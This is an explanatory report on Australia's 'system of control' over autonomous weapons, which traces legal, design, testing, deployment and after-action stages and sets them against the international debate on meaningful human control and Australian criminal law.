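# Australia's System of Control over Autonomous Weapons, from Design to After-Action Review

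## Autonomous weapons and the rules that govern attacks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than forty years. The best known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980 and shoots down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. It searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that armed forces have so far mostly used these systems against plainly military objects, such as incoming missiles, in places with few civilians. Advances in artificial intelligence and sensors are now widening the range of both targets and places.

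Governments have discussed since 2014 whether autonomous weapons need new international law. Much of the dispute is about what a human has to decide, and when. In March 2019, Australia answered that its armed forces already control the use of force through a series of stages, from law and design to after-action review. It called this series a "system of control".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

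The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, both use definitions close to the one above. These definitions exclude remotely piloted drones, because a person picks the target and fires, and software that only recommends targets to an officer, because it applies no force itself. American policy also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. An example would be a missile that homes in on one ship chosen by the crew that fired it.

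The word "select" is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. The operator ordinarily loads a target profile, which describes a kind of object, and the system compares its sensor data with that profile. Sari points out that there are two ways to describe this. If selecting includes choosing the category, the human and the machine select the target together. If it means only finding the particular object, the machine selects the target alone, but this description leaves out the human's contribution. The difference matters for Australia's argument because, under the first reading, early human decisions are part of choosing the target rather than only preparation for it.

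States have also disagreed about how advanced the machine must be. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that Russia wanted in 2018 to discuss future systems with "advanced" artificial intelligence and to leave existing weapons aside. India suggested in 2019 that the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, should be a key characteristic. Costa Rica and Peru thought this too restrictive. Such a test would exclude the Phalanx and most weapons like it.

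On 4 September 2026, the group of government experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva agreed on wording that covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the text excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. The group's chair explained the limits of this exception in a session transcribed by the United Nations. It can apply when attackers have picked out a group of targets themselves, such as one particular enemy formation, but not when they have only named a class of objects and the machine decides which members of the class to engage.

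The agreed wording has not settled the matter. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final text requires only that the components operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that the looser wording could cover a sensor or a data-processing centre merely because it can feed information to a weapon, and that such equipment might then need its own legal review. The chair called the text a "working characterization", and Türkiye put on record that it regards the wording as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

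### Activation, engagement and the loop

Activation is the human act that starts a weapon's autonomous operation in a given place and for a given time. Engagement is the use of force against one particular target. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may fire seconds after it detects a threat, though the crew may have switched it on much earlier. A weapon that searches for its targets can strike minutes or hours after the decision to launch it.

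Suppose that at ten o'clock an officer launches an armed drone to search a stretch of road for two hours and strike any vehicle that matches a certain type of armoured troop carrier. The launch is the activation. At twenty past eleven the drone finds a match and dives on it, which is the engagement. At launch, the officer knows what type of vehicle the drone will look for, where and for how long, and perhaps has that morning's intelligence about civilians nearby, but does not know which carrier the drone will find or who will be standing next to it. Human judgement at engagement would mean that a person assessed that particular carrier in its circumstances before the drone struck.

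People often describe the human role as being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The terms come from a typology by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, which SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) sets out in its survey of existing weapons. With a human in the loop, the drone would report the carrier and wait for the officer to approve the strike. With a human on the loop, it would attack unless the officer, who is watching, called it off. With a human out of the loop, it would attack and nobody would be able to approve or stop it.

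These labels are useful but coarse. The same drone might fit any of the three, depending on its settings and on whether its radio link still works. The value of supervision from "on" the loop depends on how much time and information the supervisor has. An officer who sees a blurred image two seconds before impact can hardly veto the strike in practice, though in theory they could. Even when humans are "out of the loop", someone has set the profile, drawn the search area and launched the drone, and somebody else has tested it and trained the officer. Australia's 2019 paper is about decisions of this kind.

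### Three rules for attacks, and one for new weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. Its central text on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Australia is a party to that protocol. Three of the protocol's rules recur throughout the debate on autonomous weapons.

- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52): attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
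- Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57): attackers must not go ahead if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions (Article 57): those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one, and must take feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

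The rules depend on one another. As Sari notes, a person must know that a target is a military objective before they can properly weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of destroying it. In the drone example, the officer can be fairly sure at launch that armoured troop carriers of that type belong to the enemy. But the officer can only estimate whether the carrier on the road at twenty past eleven is still a lawful target, and whether a crowd has gathered round it. Lawyers disagree about how much of the checking Article 57 allows a person to finish beforehand.

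How much this matters depends heavily on the setting. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre, contrasts a battle in open desert or a hunt for submarines with fighting in a city. A machine with a limited ability to distinguish civilians from combatants might comply with the rules where civilians are unlikely to be present, but it would need to be far more discriminating in a city. The article adds, reasonably, that proportionality has no precise formula and that human soldiers struggle with it too. Still, a soldier who is unsure can hold fire and look again, while a weapon will do so only if its designers have built in that response.

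Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law binding on that state would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this legal review itself.

### The Geneva talks and the rule of consensus

Most of the argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon and bind only the states that join them. A 1995 protocol, for example, banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. The parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and in 2017 handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (the CCW expert group). All the treaty's parties may attend the group, along with observer states, international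 organisations and campaign groups.

The group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single objector can keep a phrase out. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that "human control" was removed as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 final report at the insistence of the United States delegation. The group did agree on eleven guiding principles that year. One of them accepts that interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms" and may happen at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, provided that use of the weapon complies with international law. The wording is broad because the states could not agree on the type or degree of control required at each stage, and Australia's approach fits easily within it, as do many others.

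The same procedure shaped the outcome in November 2026, when the treaty's parties met to decide what should follow the September text. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the meeting ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The experts now have until 2028. A few weeks earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, 163 states had voted for a draft resolution urging negotiations and five had voted against, according to 日本時事新聞.

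### What supporters mean by meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want the law to adopt the standard of "meaningful human control". The phrase came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision. It has no agreed definition, and the organisation treated "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement as near equivalents. The Australian Army article breaks the idea into three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and design, testing and proper operator training make control over the weapon effective.

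Design, testing and training are therefore part of the standard itself, and supporters of meaningful human control agree with Australia on their value. They disagree with Australia about the other two components, especially how specific the operator's knowledge must be. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks. Wareham (2018), speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, called for a prohibition on weapons that fall below an acceptable level of control. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would ban systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and would require such control over all others.

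Supporters of a separate principle of human control fear that nobody will answer for a machine that behaves unpredictably, object morally to handing a machine the decision to kill, and doubt that software can make the qualitative judgements that IHL requires. Critics reply that a separate principle is unnecessary because the existing rules already make commanders exercise control. The Australian Army article takes this view. Australia and the United States also objected to the word "control" in 2019, arguing that people could interpret it in different and even contradictory ways.

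The September 2026 text includes some of what the supporters wanted. It calls for human judgement and control, suitable limits on types of target, duration and area, and a means of stopping or disabling the weapon where feasible. It does not ban weapons that target people, although the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged the group to add such a ban. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia would leave the forms and methods of control to each state, while Austria, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law.

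### Australia's position in 2017 and 2018

Australia (2017) told the expert group's first meeting that a "sweeping prohibition" would be premature, and that Article 36 reviews were particularly important for ensuring that new weapons comply with the law. It also worried that armed groups and irresponsible actors would acquire cheap autonomous weapons. That concern is somewhat at odds with its preference for existing law, since Australia's own reviews do not restrain anyone else's weapons. An Australian Senate committee had already recommended that the government support international efforts to establish a regulatory regime.

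A week later, in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017), Australia went further and spoke of the "logical impossibility" of uncontrolled or unpredictable systems having military utility or passing weapons reviews. The argument has some merit, because commanders have little use for a weapon that may do anything at all, but it deals with an extreme case. Campaigners who ask for control over individual attacks also worry about the drone on the road, which may be predictable, thoroughly tested and lawful to own, and still strike a carrier that no person has looked at.

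In April 2018 Australia welcomed discussion of how advances in weapons might increase precision and help commanders meet their legal obligations (Australia, 2018). By November it was calling a ban "premature at this stage", because states had no agreed definition and no broad understanding of the technology or of how armed forces might use it (Australia, 2018). The agreement of September 2026 has since weakened, but not removed, the objection about definitions. In the same November statement, Australia also asked that the talks pay more attention to the realities of conflict, including how modern militaries exercise human control. Four months later it presented its own account of that control, the "system of control", to the expert group in Geneva (Digital Watch, *UN GGE on LAWS*, 2019).

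## How the 2019 paper joins the stages into one system

When the CCW expert group met on 25 March 2019, it was considering how humans take part in the use of force over the life cycle of weapons that already operate with some autonomy, and how states ensure that someone is responsible. Australia answered with a working paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It is one of six government papers in Reaching Critical Will's archive of the talks, *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

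Digital Watch reports that Australia submitted the paper alongside one from 2018, which explained how Australia carries out legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36. The 2019 paper placed that review within a much longer series of decisions, most of which a modern military makes about any weapon it buys.

Both papers were part of a debate over whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) quotes a 2020 concept document in which the Australian Defence Force (ADF) describes the two papers as "an attempt to demonstrate" that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for current and envisaged weapons. In 2019 Australia still saw no need for a specific ban. The system of control is therefore both a description of how the ADF works and a reason for not negotiating new rules, and it may describe the ADF's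 work accurately without showing that existing law is sufficient.

### The nine stages

Devitt and Copeland reproduce the titles of the nine stages. They appear here in the paper's order, each with a short gloss.

1. Legal and Policy Framework: the law that binds Australia and the government's directions to its forces.
2. Design and Development: what the weapon can do and what its makers prevent it from doing.
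3. Testing, Evaluation and Review: evidence about how the weapon performs and whether its use would be lawful.
4. Acceptance, Training and Certification: the weapon enters service and people qualify to use it.
5. Pre-deployment Selection: the choice of weapons for a particular operation.
6. Weapon Use Parameters: limits on how, where and against what the weapon may operate.
7. Pre-deployment Certification and Training: preparation for that operation.
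8. Strategic and Military Controls for the Use of Force: rules of engagement, targeting directives and similar orders.
9. After-Action Evaluation: the study of what happened.

The first four stages concern a weapon in general, and a government may finish them years before it knows which war the weapon will be used in. Stages five to eight concern a particular operation. Sanders (2024) writes in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the whole sequence may take decades from the first idea to deployment. Sanders, a legal researcher at the University of Queensland and a former Australian Army officer, gives the most detailed public assessment of the system by someone who broadly favours it.

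None of the nine stage titles refers to engagement. The list moves from controls on the use of force to the evaluation of force already used, and the strike on a particular target falls somewhere between them. A commander could use stage six or stage eight to require that a person approve every strike, but the ADF could also pass a weapon through all nine stages without that requirement. The system provides stages at which to make decisions about human control, but its structure alone does not determine those decisions.

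### How one stage limits the next

Australia told the expert group that its system "incrementally builds upon itself". For example, suppose the designers of the armed drone that searches a road for armoured troop carriers train its recognition software on one type of carrier. Testers then find the software works well in daylight on open ground and badly in towns, so the legal reviewers approve the drone for open ground in daylight only. Instructors teach operators that limit. A commander's orders narrow it further, to three rural roads north of a river. By the time the officer launches the drone at ten o'clock, he or she has little left to choose except the road and the length of the search.

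Each decision removes options that, in principle, nobody at a later stage can restore. In Sanders's legal example, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive depends on the military situation, the time, the place and the physical surroundings. If a weapon cannot assess those things adequately, people at the programming or deployment stage can block its use for strikes where they would matter. This is probably the most persuasive feature of the Australian approach, because it does not depend on a machine's ability to judge whether harm to civilians is excessive.

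However, a limit has no effect unless it reaches the people who use the weapon. The officer with the drone may have joined the army after the tests finished, and will know about the trouble in towns only if someone wrote it down, passed it on and turned it into an order. Sanders therefore wants Australia to specify how later stages enforce the limits set in earlier ones. She expects this to be harder than for ordinary weapons, because the orders will have to describe permitted uses in much finer detail.

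The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) partly meet this request. They require every AI capability to have a named official, the Accountable Officer, at each point in its life. Before handing over a capability, that officer must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the next Accountable Officer. The handover must also cover the "control model", which describes how the user and the technology interact and how human control operates while the system runs.

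These rules are sensible, but they mostly govern communication between officials. Sanders thinks the real test comes in the field, when an operator must understand the system's limits well enough to deploy it in a situation nobody foresaw. Even a perfectly documented limit does little to help an officer who can't tell whether the road ahead counts as open ground.

After-action evaluation sends information back to the earlier stages. If the drone hits a tracked farm vehicle at dusk, the evaluators might tell the designers to add farm machinery to the training data, the testers to run trials in poor light, and the commander to shorten the hours of operation. Sanders describes this as a feedback loop that connects all the stages. The loop lets the system correct itself, but this protects only people who might have been hit by later strikes.

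### The rifle and the soldier who fires it

Sanders compares the system with the controls on a much simpler weapon, a soldier's rifle. The government directs the military to acquire that particular rifle. Someone assesses whether it performs as expected, and someone confirms that its performance meets legal standards when soldiers use it as intended. The soldier learns how to operate it and what it cannot do. When commanders authorise its use, they control when and how the soldier may fire.

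The comparison corrects the common view that human control means one person deciding to pull a trigger. A badly made rifle or a reckless order can kill civilians however conscientious the soldier is, and the soldier cannot fix either. Sanders similarly criticises approaches that look for compliance at one "touch" point and ignore everything that shaped the weapon beforehand.

The Canberra Working Group, an international group of scholars and practitioners, expected the same continuity. It met in Canberra in April 2019, a few weeks after Australia presented its paper. The group's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, published by E-International Relations, notes that several states use the same control procedures for conventional and remotely piloted aircraft. The group thought the essential checks would probably stay the same for autonomous versions, with incremental modifications,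 but admitted that nobody yet knew what those versions would require.

But a soldier fires the rifle and a pilot controls the remotely piloted aircraft, so in both cases the earlier controls add to human judgement at engagement. A soldier may see a man step into the road, notice that he is carrying a spade, and not fire. With an autonomous weapon, the earlier controls would also have to replace that judgement. The rifle comparison shows that control before the shot is real and important, but not that it would be enough without the soldier, because nobody has ever had to run the rifle system without one.

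Sanders points out that testing an autonomous weapon differs from testing a rifle. For a rifle, testers can count how often a bullet strikes its target within a certain distance. For an autonomous weapon, they must check whether the software correctly identifies what its sensors pick up, and whether the weapon can detect when a strike should be abandoned because something else has come within range of the blast. Reviewers then need a policy decision about what performance is good enough in a given setting, a question Sanders regards as largely unexplored even for ordinary weapons.

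### What Australia claimed, and Sanders's stronger reading

Australia made a fairly modest claim in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's summary of the session, it said that it embeds controls in military processes and equipment at every stage, and that the system would ensure accountability and responsibility. A state could accept all of this and still insist that a person assess every target, adding that assessment to the other controls.

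Sanders reads the system as reflecting the view that the law does not necessarily require direct human control at the point where a weapon takes effect. On this view, with the right design choices and controls on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could carry out lethal strikes and comply fully with the law, and no human would need to intervene after the decision to deploy it. Japan argued almost the opposite at the same 2019 session, saying that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not allow meaningful human control.

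Sanders's reading is conditional because she thinks Australia must still decide which legal rules depend so heavily on context that someone has to apply them in real time, with or without a machine's help. If the rule on proportionality is one of them, the system of control would itself require a person to apply it at the moment of engagement in many strikes. She calls the system a "useful scaffold" and asks Australia to supply the missing details. Her article therefore supports the claim that lawful strikes without later human action are conceivable, but it does not establish that Australia's present arrangements would make any particular strike lawful.

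Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, also makes a positive argument for deciding early, based on the limits of human attention. Some autonomous systems, such as those that answer a missile attack, act faster than anyone can follow. Others, such as an uncrewed vessel crossing deep ocean, do almost nothing for weeks, and their supervisors get bored and stop paying attention. With swarms, one person has to answer for many machines acting at once. In all these cases, a human formally present at the engagement may contribute very little, and training can speed up a soldier's reflexes but not careful deliberation.

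Devitt therefore proposes that commanders deliberate in advance, when they have time. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would authorise a system's future actions after working with it extensively in development, simulation, exercises and trials. In simulation, engineers would slow down a fast system so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

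This idea is more demanding than pointing to the number of controls, because the people who authorise the weapon must think through the situations it may meet. But the medical comparison fails in an important way, because a patient gives instructions about their own body and accepts the risk of having foreseen the future badly, whereas a commander's directive puts that risk largely on other people. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such a directive to meet legal and ethical concerns.

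### Do more stages mean fewer mistakes?

A long series of controls is appealing partly because people expect one stage to catch what another has missed. A simple calculation with invented figures shows when they are right.

Suppose that four stages each check for a certain kind of error, such as a drone's tendency to mistake civilian vehicles for troop carriers, and that each stage misses 10% of such errors. If the misses are independent, so that a failure at one stage says nothing about the next, the share of errors that passes all four is

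0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each stage's misses have one cause in common. Perhaps everyone has assumed that only soldiers drive tracked vehicles in the area. A tenth of 10% is 1%, so for 1% of all errors the four stages fail together. Among the remaining 99%, each stage still misses 9 in 99, or one in eleven, and these misses are independent. The total is

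0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)⁴ ≈ 0.01 + 0.00007 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 100.

The average stage is exactly as good as before, yet a hundred times as many errors get through. Adding stages hardly helps either:

| Number of stages | Errors that pass if all misses are independent | Errors that pass if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
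| 9 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The second assumption is much closer to how the Australian system works. Sanders explains that legal reviewers base their review on testing data and information from the weapon's developers. Trainers presumably teach what the tests have shown, and commanders write their orders around it. Each stage therefore passes on its mistakes as well as its limits to the stages that build on it.

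A shared mistake can easily begin with the environment. In a paper to the expert group (United Nations, 2019), the ICRC warned that every autonomous weapon will always be somewhat unpredictable because it interacts with its surroundings. Limits on the task, area and time of operation might reduce the problem to some extent. The calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only how many existing errors go undetected. A drone that flies for twenty minutes over an empty road has fewer chances to go wrong than one with the same flaw that flies for two hours past a village. Early stages can therefore help a great deal by narrowing the weapon's use, even if they don't detect the flaw.

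The arithmetic also suggests that an additional check is worth having if it does not share the other stages' assumption about tracked vehicles. A fifth stage that relies on that assumption leaves the result at about 1 in 100, while one that does not rely on it and catches errors as well as the others lowers the result to about 1 in 1,000. In March 2024 Sanders told a parliamentary inquiry that each AI capability used in targeting needs "independent assurance" before anyone relies on it (Parliament of Australia, *Artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons related issues*). A separate test team with its own data would be one way to provide it.

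A person who looks at the vehicle on the road at twenty past eleven could be another safeguard, because that person has information that did not exist when the earlier stages finished. This holds only if the person sees something different. RAND Australia, a research organisation, warned the same inquiry about automation bias, the tendency of even trained and experienced people to trust a machine over their own judgement. An officer who sees a blurred shape that the software has wrongly labelled "troop carrier" is likely to repeat the mistake.

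### Official wording since 2019

The idea of control spread over a weapon's life has lasted in international texts. In 2019, states added only one guiding principle to their list from the year before, according to the campaigning group Article 36 (2019). That principle covers human-machine interaction across a weapon's life cycle, and the United Nations (2022) later reprinted it. The addition suited Australia's case, though the timing does not prove that Australia's paper caused it.

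Defence later used a slightly different name at home. It told the parliamentary inquiry that it follows a "system of controls" for all technologies, including autonomous weapons, and that these layers of governance architecture, policies and procedures allow it to manage risks at the operational and technical levels. The plural may be accidental, but it fits a change of emphasis from how humans control force, in 2019, to how an organisation manages risk, by 2024. The two are related, but a description of risk management does not specify who judges a target.

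The parliamentary subcommittee was satisfied that existing humanitarian law, and Article 36 in particular, can regulate these weapons, but two passages in its chapter weaken that endorsement. It stated that Defence "will need to develop" test and evaluation frameworks that can verify AI-enabled systems, so it regarded at least one stage as unfinished. It also understood autonomous weapons generally to require a human in or on the loop for a decision to inflict harm. Yet the Australian Army's framework, as RAND described it to the inquiry, includes a level of autonomy at which a human starts the process and the system then acts independently. The subcommittee discussed such weapons separately, but it did not explain whether it would still have confidence in the controls if the human were removed from the loop. The Australian Human Rights Commission told it that lethal technology that cannot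 function with an informed human in the loop should be prohibited.

Australia also sent its views on lethal autonomous weapons to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024. The United Nations (2024) printed the headings of that submission, which include "Human involvement and control" and "Risk mitigation measures". In August 2025 Australia made a second submission, on military AI in general. *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (Australian Government, 2025) stated that all Australian defence technologies are subject to technical, legal and doctrinal "multi-layered control measures", including testing and training. The submission concentrated on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, which Australia prefers to discuss in the CCW, but its statement about all defence technologies includes them.

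Seven weeks later, Foreign Minister Penny Wong used far stronger language in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), saying that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". She had just spoken of AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems, and she contrasted AI with leaders restrained by judgement, responsibility and conscience. Critics soon compared the sentence with Australia's conduct, as in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*.

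Whether Wong's statement fits the system of control depends on what she meant by the decision of life and death. If she meant the decision to deploy a weapon against a certain kind of target, in a certain place and for a certain time, then humans make it and the machine carries it out. On this reading, all the official texts are consistent with one another and with the strike Sanders describes, which involves no later human action. If she meant the decision to attack a particular person or vehicle, then such a strike delegates that decision to the machine, which Wong said must never happen.

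She objected that AI cannot be held accountable. The system of control addresses this objection by always leaving some human official accountable. Her appeal to human conscience is harder to satisfy in advance, because people often feel pangs of conscience when they see who is about to be harmed, and an official can be fully accountable for a strike without ever having seen its target.

The Australian Department of Defence's policy settings lean towards the first reading. They state that human judgement and accountability are central to the lawful use of AI, and they require controls at every stage of the life cycle, but they do not require a person to approve each strike. They list direct human oversight as one example of a control model, alongside human-machine teaming and machine-machine teaming, and make the Accountable Officer responsible for ensuring that the model suits the technology.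 The choice between readings will matter most in the conditions that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes, where communications have failed or a system acts faster than its commander can intervene. In those conditions, a drone could fly under a rule that a human must decide to launch it, but not under a rule that a human must decide about each target.

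## National law, government direction and doctrine

The first stage of Australia's system of control is in place before anyone designs a particular weapon. It includes the law, the government's decisions about what to buy and when to fight, and the doctrine that guides officers in carrying out those decisions. How much these help the engineers designing an armed drone depends on how specific they are.

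### From treaty duty to Australian crime

When Australia joins a treaty, it takes on duties towards other states, but the treaty does not automatically become part of Australian law. Parliament has to pass a statute before a court can punish anyone for a breach.

Australian law implements the rules on attacks mainly through Division 268 of the Criminal Code, which Parliament added in 2002, the year Australia joined the International Criminal Court. In a war between states, anyone who directs an attack against civilians can go to prison for life. The same maximum applies to anyone who launches an attack knowing that it will kill or injure civilians and that this harm will be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

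These offences are narrower than the treaty rules they are based on. Suppose the officer launches the drone without finding out that a school bus uses the road at eleven. Australia may well have breached its duty to take precautions. But Division 268 has no separate offence of failing to take precautions, and the officer did not know that the attack would cause excessive harm.

A commander can also be guilty of war crimes that other people commit. Section 268.115 applies to commanders who knew, or were reckless about whether, forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit an offence, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in response. The International Criminal Court's statute sets a lower threshold by also covering military commanders who should have known. Section 268.115 also makes civilian superiors, who could include officials and ministers,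 liable if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. The section is written for offences committed by subordinates, so it is a poor fit for a mistake that only the software made.

The Code is broad in other respects. Division 268 applies wherever the conduct took place and whatever the suspect's nationality, although the Attorney-General must consent to a prosecution. The Code also covers companies, and people who intentionally help someone else to commit an offence. A manufacturer or programmer could therefore face charges in principle, but someone who made an honest design mistake would lack the required guilty state of mind.

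The Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, which is probably more useful from day to day, allows service tribunals to punish members of the ADF for disobeying a lawful command, breaching a general order or performing their duties negligently. It also covers civilians who accompany the force and have agreed to come under its discipline, but generally not the contractor who wrote a weapon's software. If a commander orders operators to fly a drone only in daylight, an operator who knowingly launches it at night commits an offence even if nobody gets hurt. The Act can therefore enforce limits that began in testing or legal review, provided that somebody turns them into orders.

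Parliament has also banned some weapons outright. The Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Act 1998 makes it an offence to place, possess, develop or acquire mines that explode because a person touches or comes near them. A Claymore, a directional charge that soldiers set up in front of their position, is lawful if a soldier watches the ground and fires it, but banned if a tripwire sets it off. Australian law therefore already makes the legality of this one weapon depend on whether a human decides to fire it at the moment of engagement.

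By contrast, the ability to find its own target helps exempt a weapon from the ban on cluster munitions, which Parliament added to the Criminal Code in 2012. The ban follows the treaty's definition, which excludes a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself, and is designed to detect and engage a single target object. Neither statute sets a general rule for autonomous weapons. Together they suggest that Parliament has responded to the harm that particular weapons do to civilians, and has not treated autonomy as good or bad in itself.

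### What the government asks for

The Australian government can send forces to war without a vote in Parliament, and ministers normally make that decision in the National Security Committee of Cabinet. Under the Defence Act 1903, the defence minister has general control of the Defence Force, while the Chief of the Defence Force commands it. Ministers set the aims and limits of an operation, which officers then turn into rules of engagement. These aims, limits and rules come too late to help designers, who work instead from the government's acquisition plans.

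Those plans provide for more autonomy. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) lists advances in AI and autonomous systems among the developments changing the character of war. In the Department's *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026), ministers announced a ten-year spending plan that allocates A$425 billion and gives priority to expanding autonomous and uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air. In The Strategist's *NDS 2026*, the analyst Malcolm Davis welcomed the extra money for the Ghost Bat jet aircraft and the Ghost Shark submarine, which he calls semi-autonomous. He says they add combat power for less than crewed machines would cost.

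The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) includes autonomous systems and AI among six research priorities. The trade publication EX2 noted that "autonomous systems" replaced "Trusted Autonomy" from the 2024 list, though the change may mean nothing. Such a priority gives engineers very little guidance, because the research could lead to a drone that only scouts or one that finds and attacks targets on its own.

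### What doctrine tells a commander

Doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces operate. The ADF's 2006 manual on the law of armed conflict restates for commanders the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Sanders compares the ADF's six-step targeting process with the system of control because the process builds the legal rules into the planning of an attack.

Ian Henderson, an Australian military lawyer, describes the steps roughly as follows. The attackers observe the target and its surroundings, confirm that it is a military objective, look for ways to reduce harm to civilians, and weigh the remaining harm against the military advantage. They attack only after completing these steps, and they keep watching and call off the attack if any of those assessments changes.

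The officer can do much of this when launching the drone, but a person or machine still has to keep watch until the strike. The process sets out what the attackers must assess but does not specify whether a person or a machine must carry out any of the steps.

When Australia ratified Additional Protocol I in 1991, it declared its understanding that commanders necessarily decide on the information available to them "at the relevant time". For a soldier with a rifle, that is the moment of firing, but for an autonomous drone it could be the launch or the strike, and the declaration does not indicate which.

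The ADF's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020) stated that existing doctrine did not sufficiently consider these systems, and listed doctrine among the subjects that needed more work. The document, whose lead author was Squadron Leader Robert Vine, is meant to guide acquisition, operations and training. It carries less authority than doctrine because, as a concept, it describes a possible future force for Defence to test.

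A Defence spokesperson also told Computerworld that the military's guiding doctrine would gain a chapter with a "clear position" on the ethics of AI-enabled weapons. Defence's 2026 AI policy does not include such a chapter in its list of related Australian government documents.

### Four levels of autonomy on two scales

Vine and the Army use nearly the same four terms for autonomous machines, but Vine puts the machine's sophistication and the human's role on separate scales. The Army's framework, as RAND described it to the parliamentary inquiry, assigns a human role to each type of machine.

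| Category | How the machine works, in the 2020 concept | What the human does, in the Army's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Can do little without its operator | Operates it from a distance |
| Automatic | Responds to stimuli according to fixed rules | Stays in the loop |
| Autonomic | Carries out a task that a human has defined, using probabilities | Supervises the machine or gives it tasks |
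| Autonomous | Works out how to reach a goal and can change its methods | Starts the loop, after which the machine acts independently |

The difference matters most for simple weapons. Vine's example of an automatic system is an air-defence weapon in self-defence mode, which engages anything that meets its preset criteria unless an operator overrides it. In the Army's framework, "automatic" implies a human in the loop, but this operator is only on the loop. Vine also classes mines as automatic, though nobody supervises them. A single scale from "remote" to "autonomous" tends to hide the fact that even a very crude machine can leave the human with almost no role.

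In *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, a submission to the 2020 concept, Milani found the Army's levels of autonomy hard to specify clearly. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which follows simple rules yet copes with a changing room and needs little human help. He proposed levels modelled on those for self-driving cars, which are more specific about the tasks that pass from human to machine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) Strategy V2.0* page now similarly recommends considering how much a human contributes, how much discretion the machine has and which part of the system works by itself.

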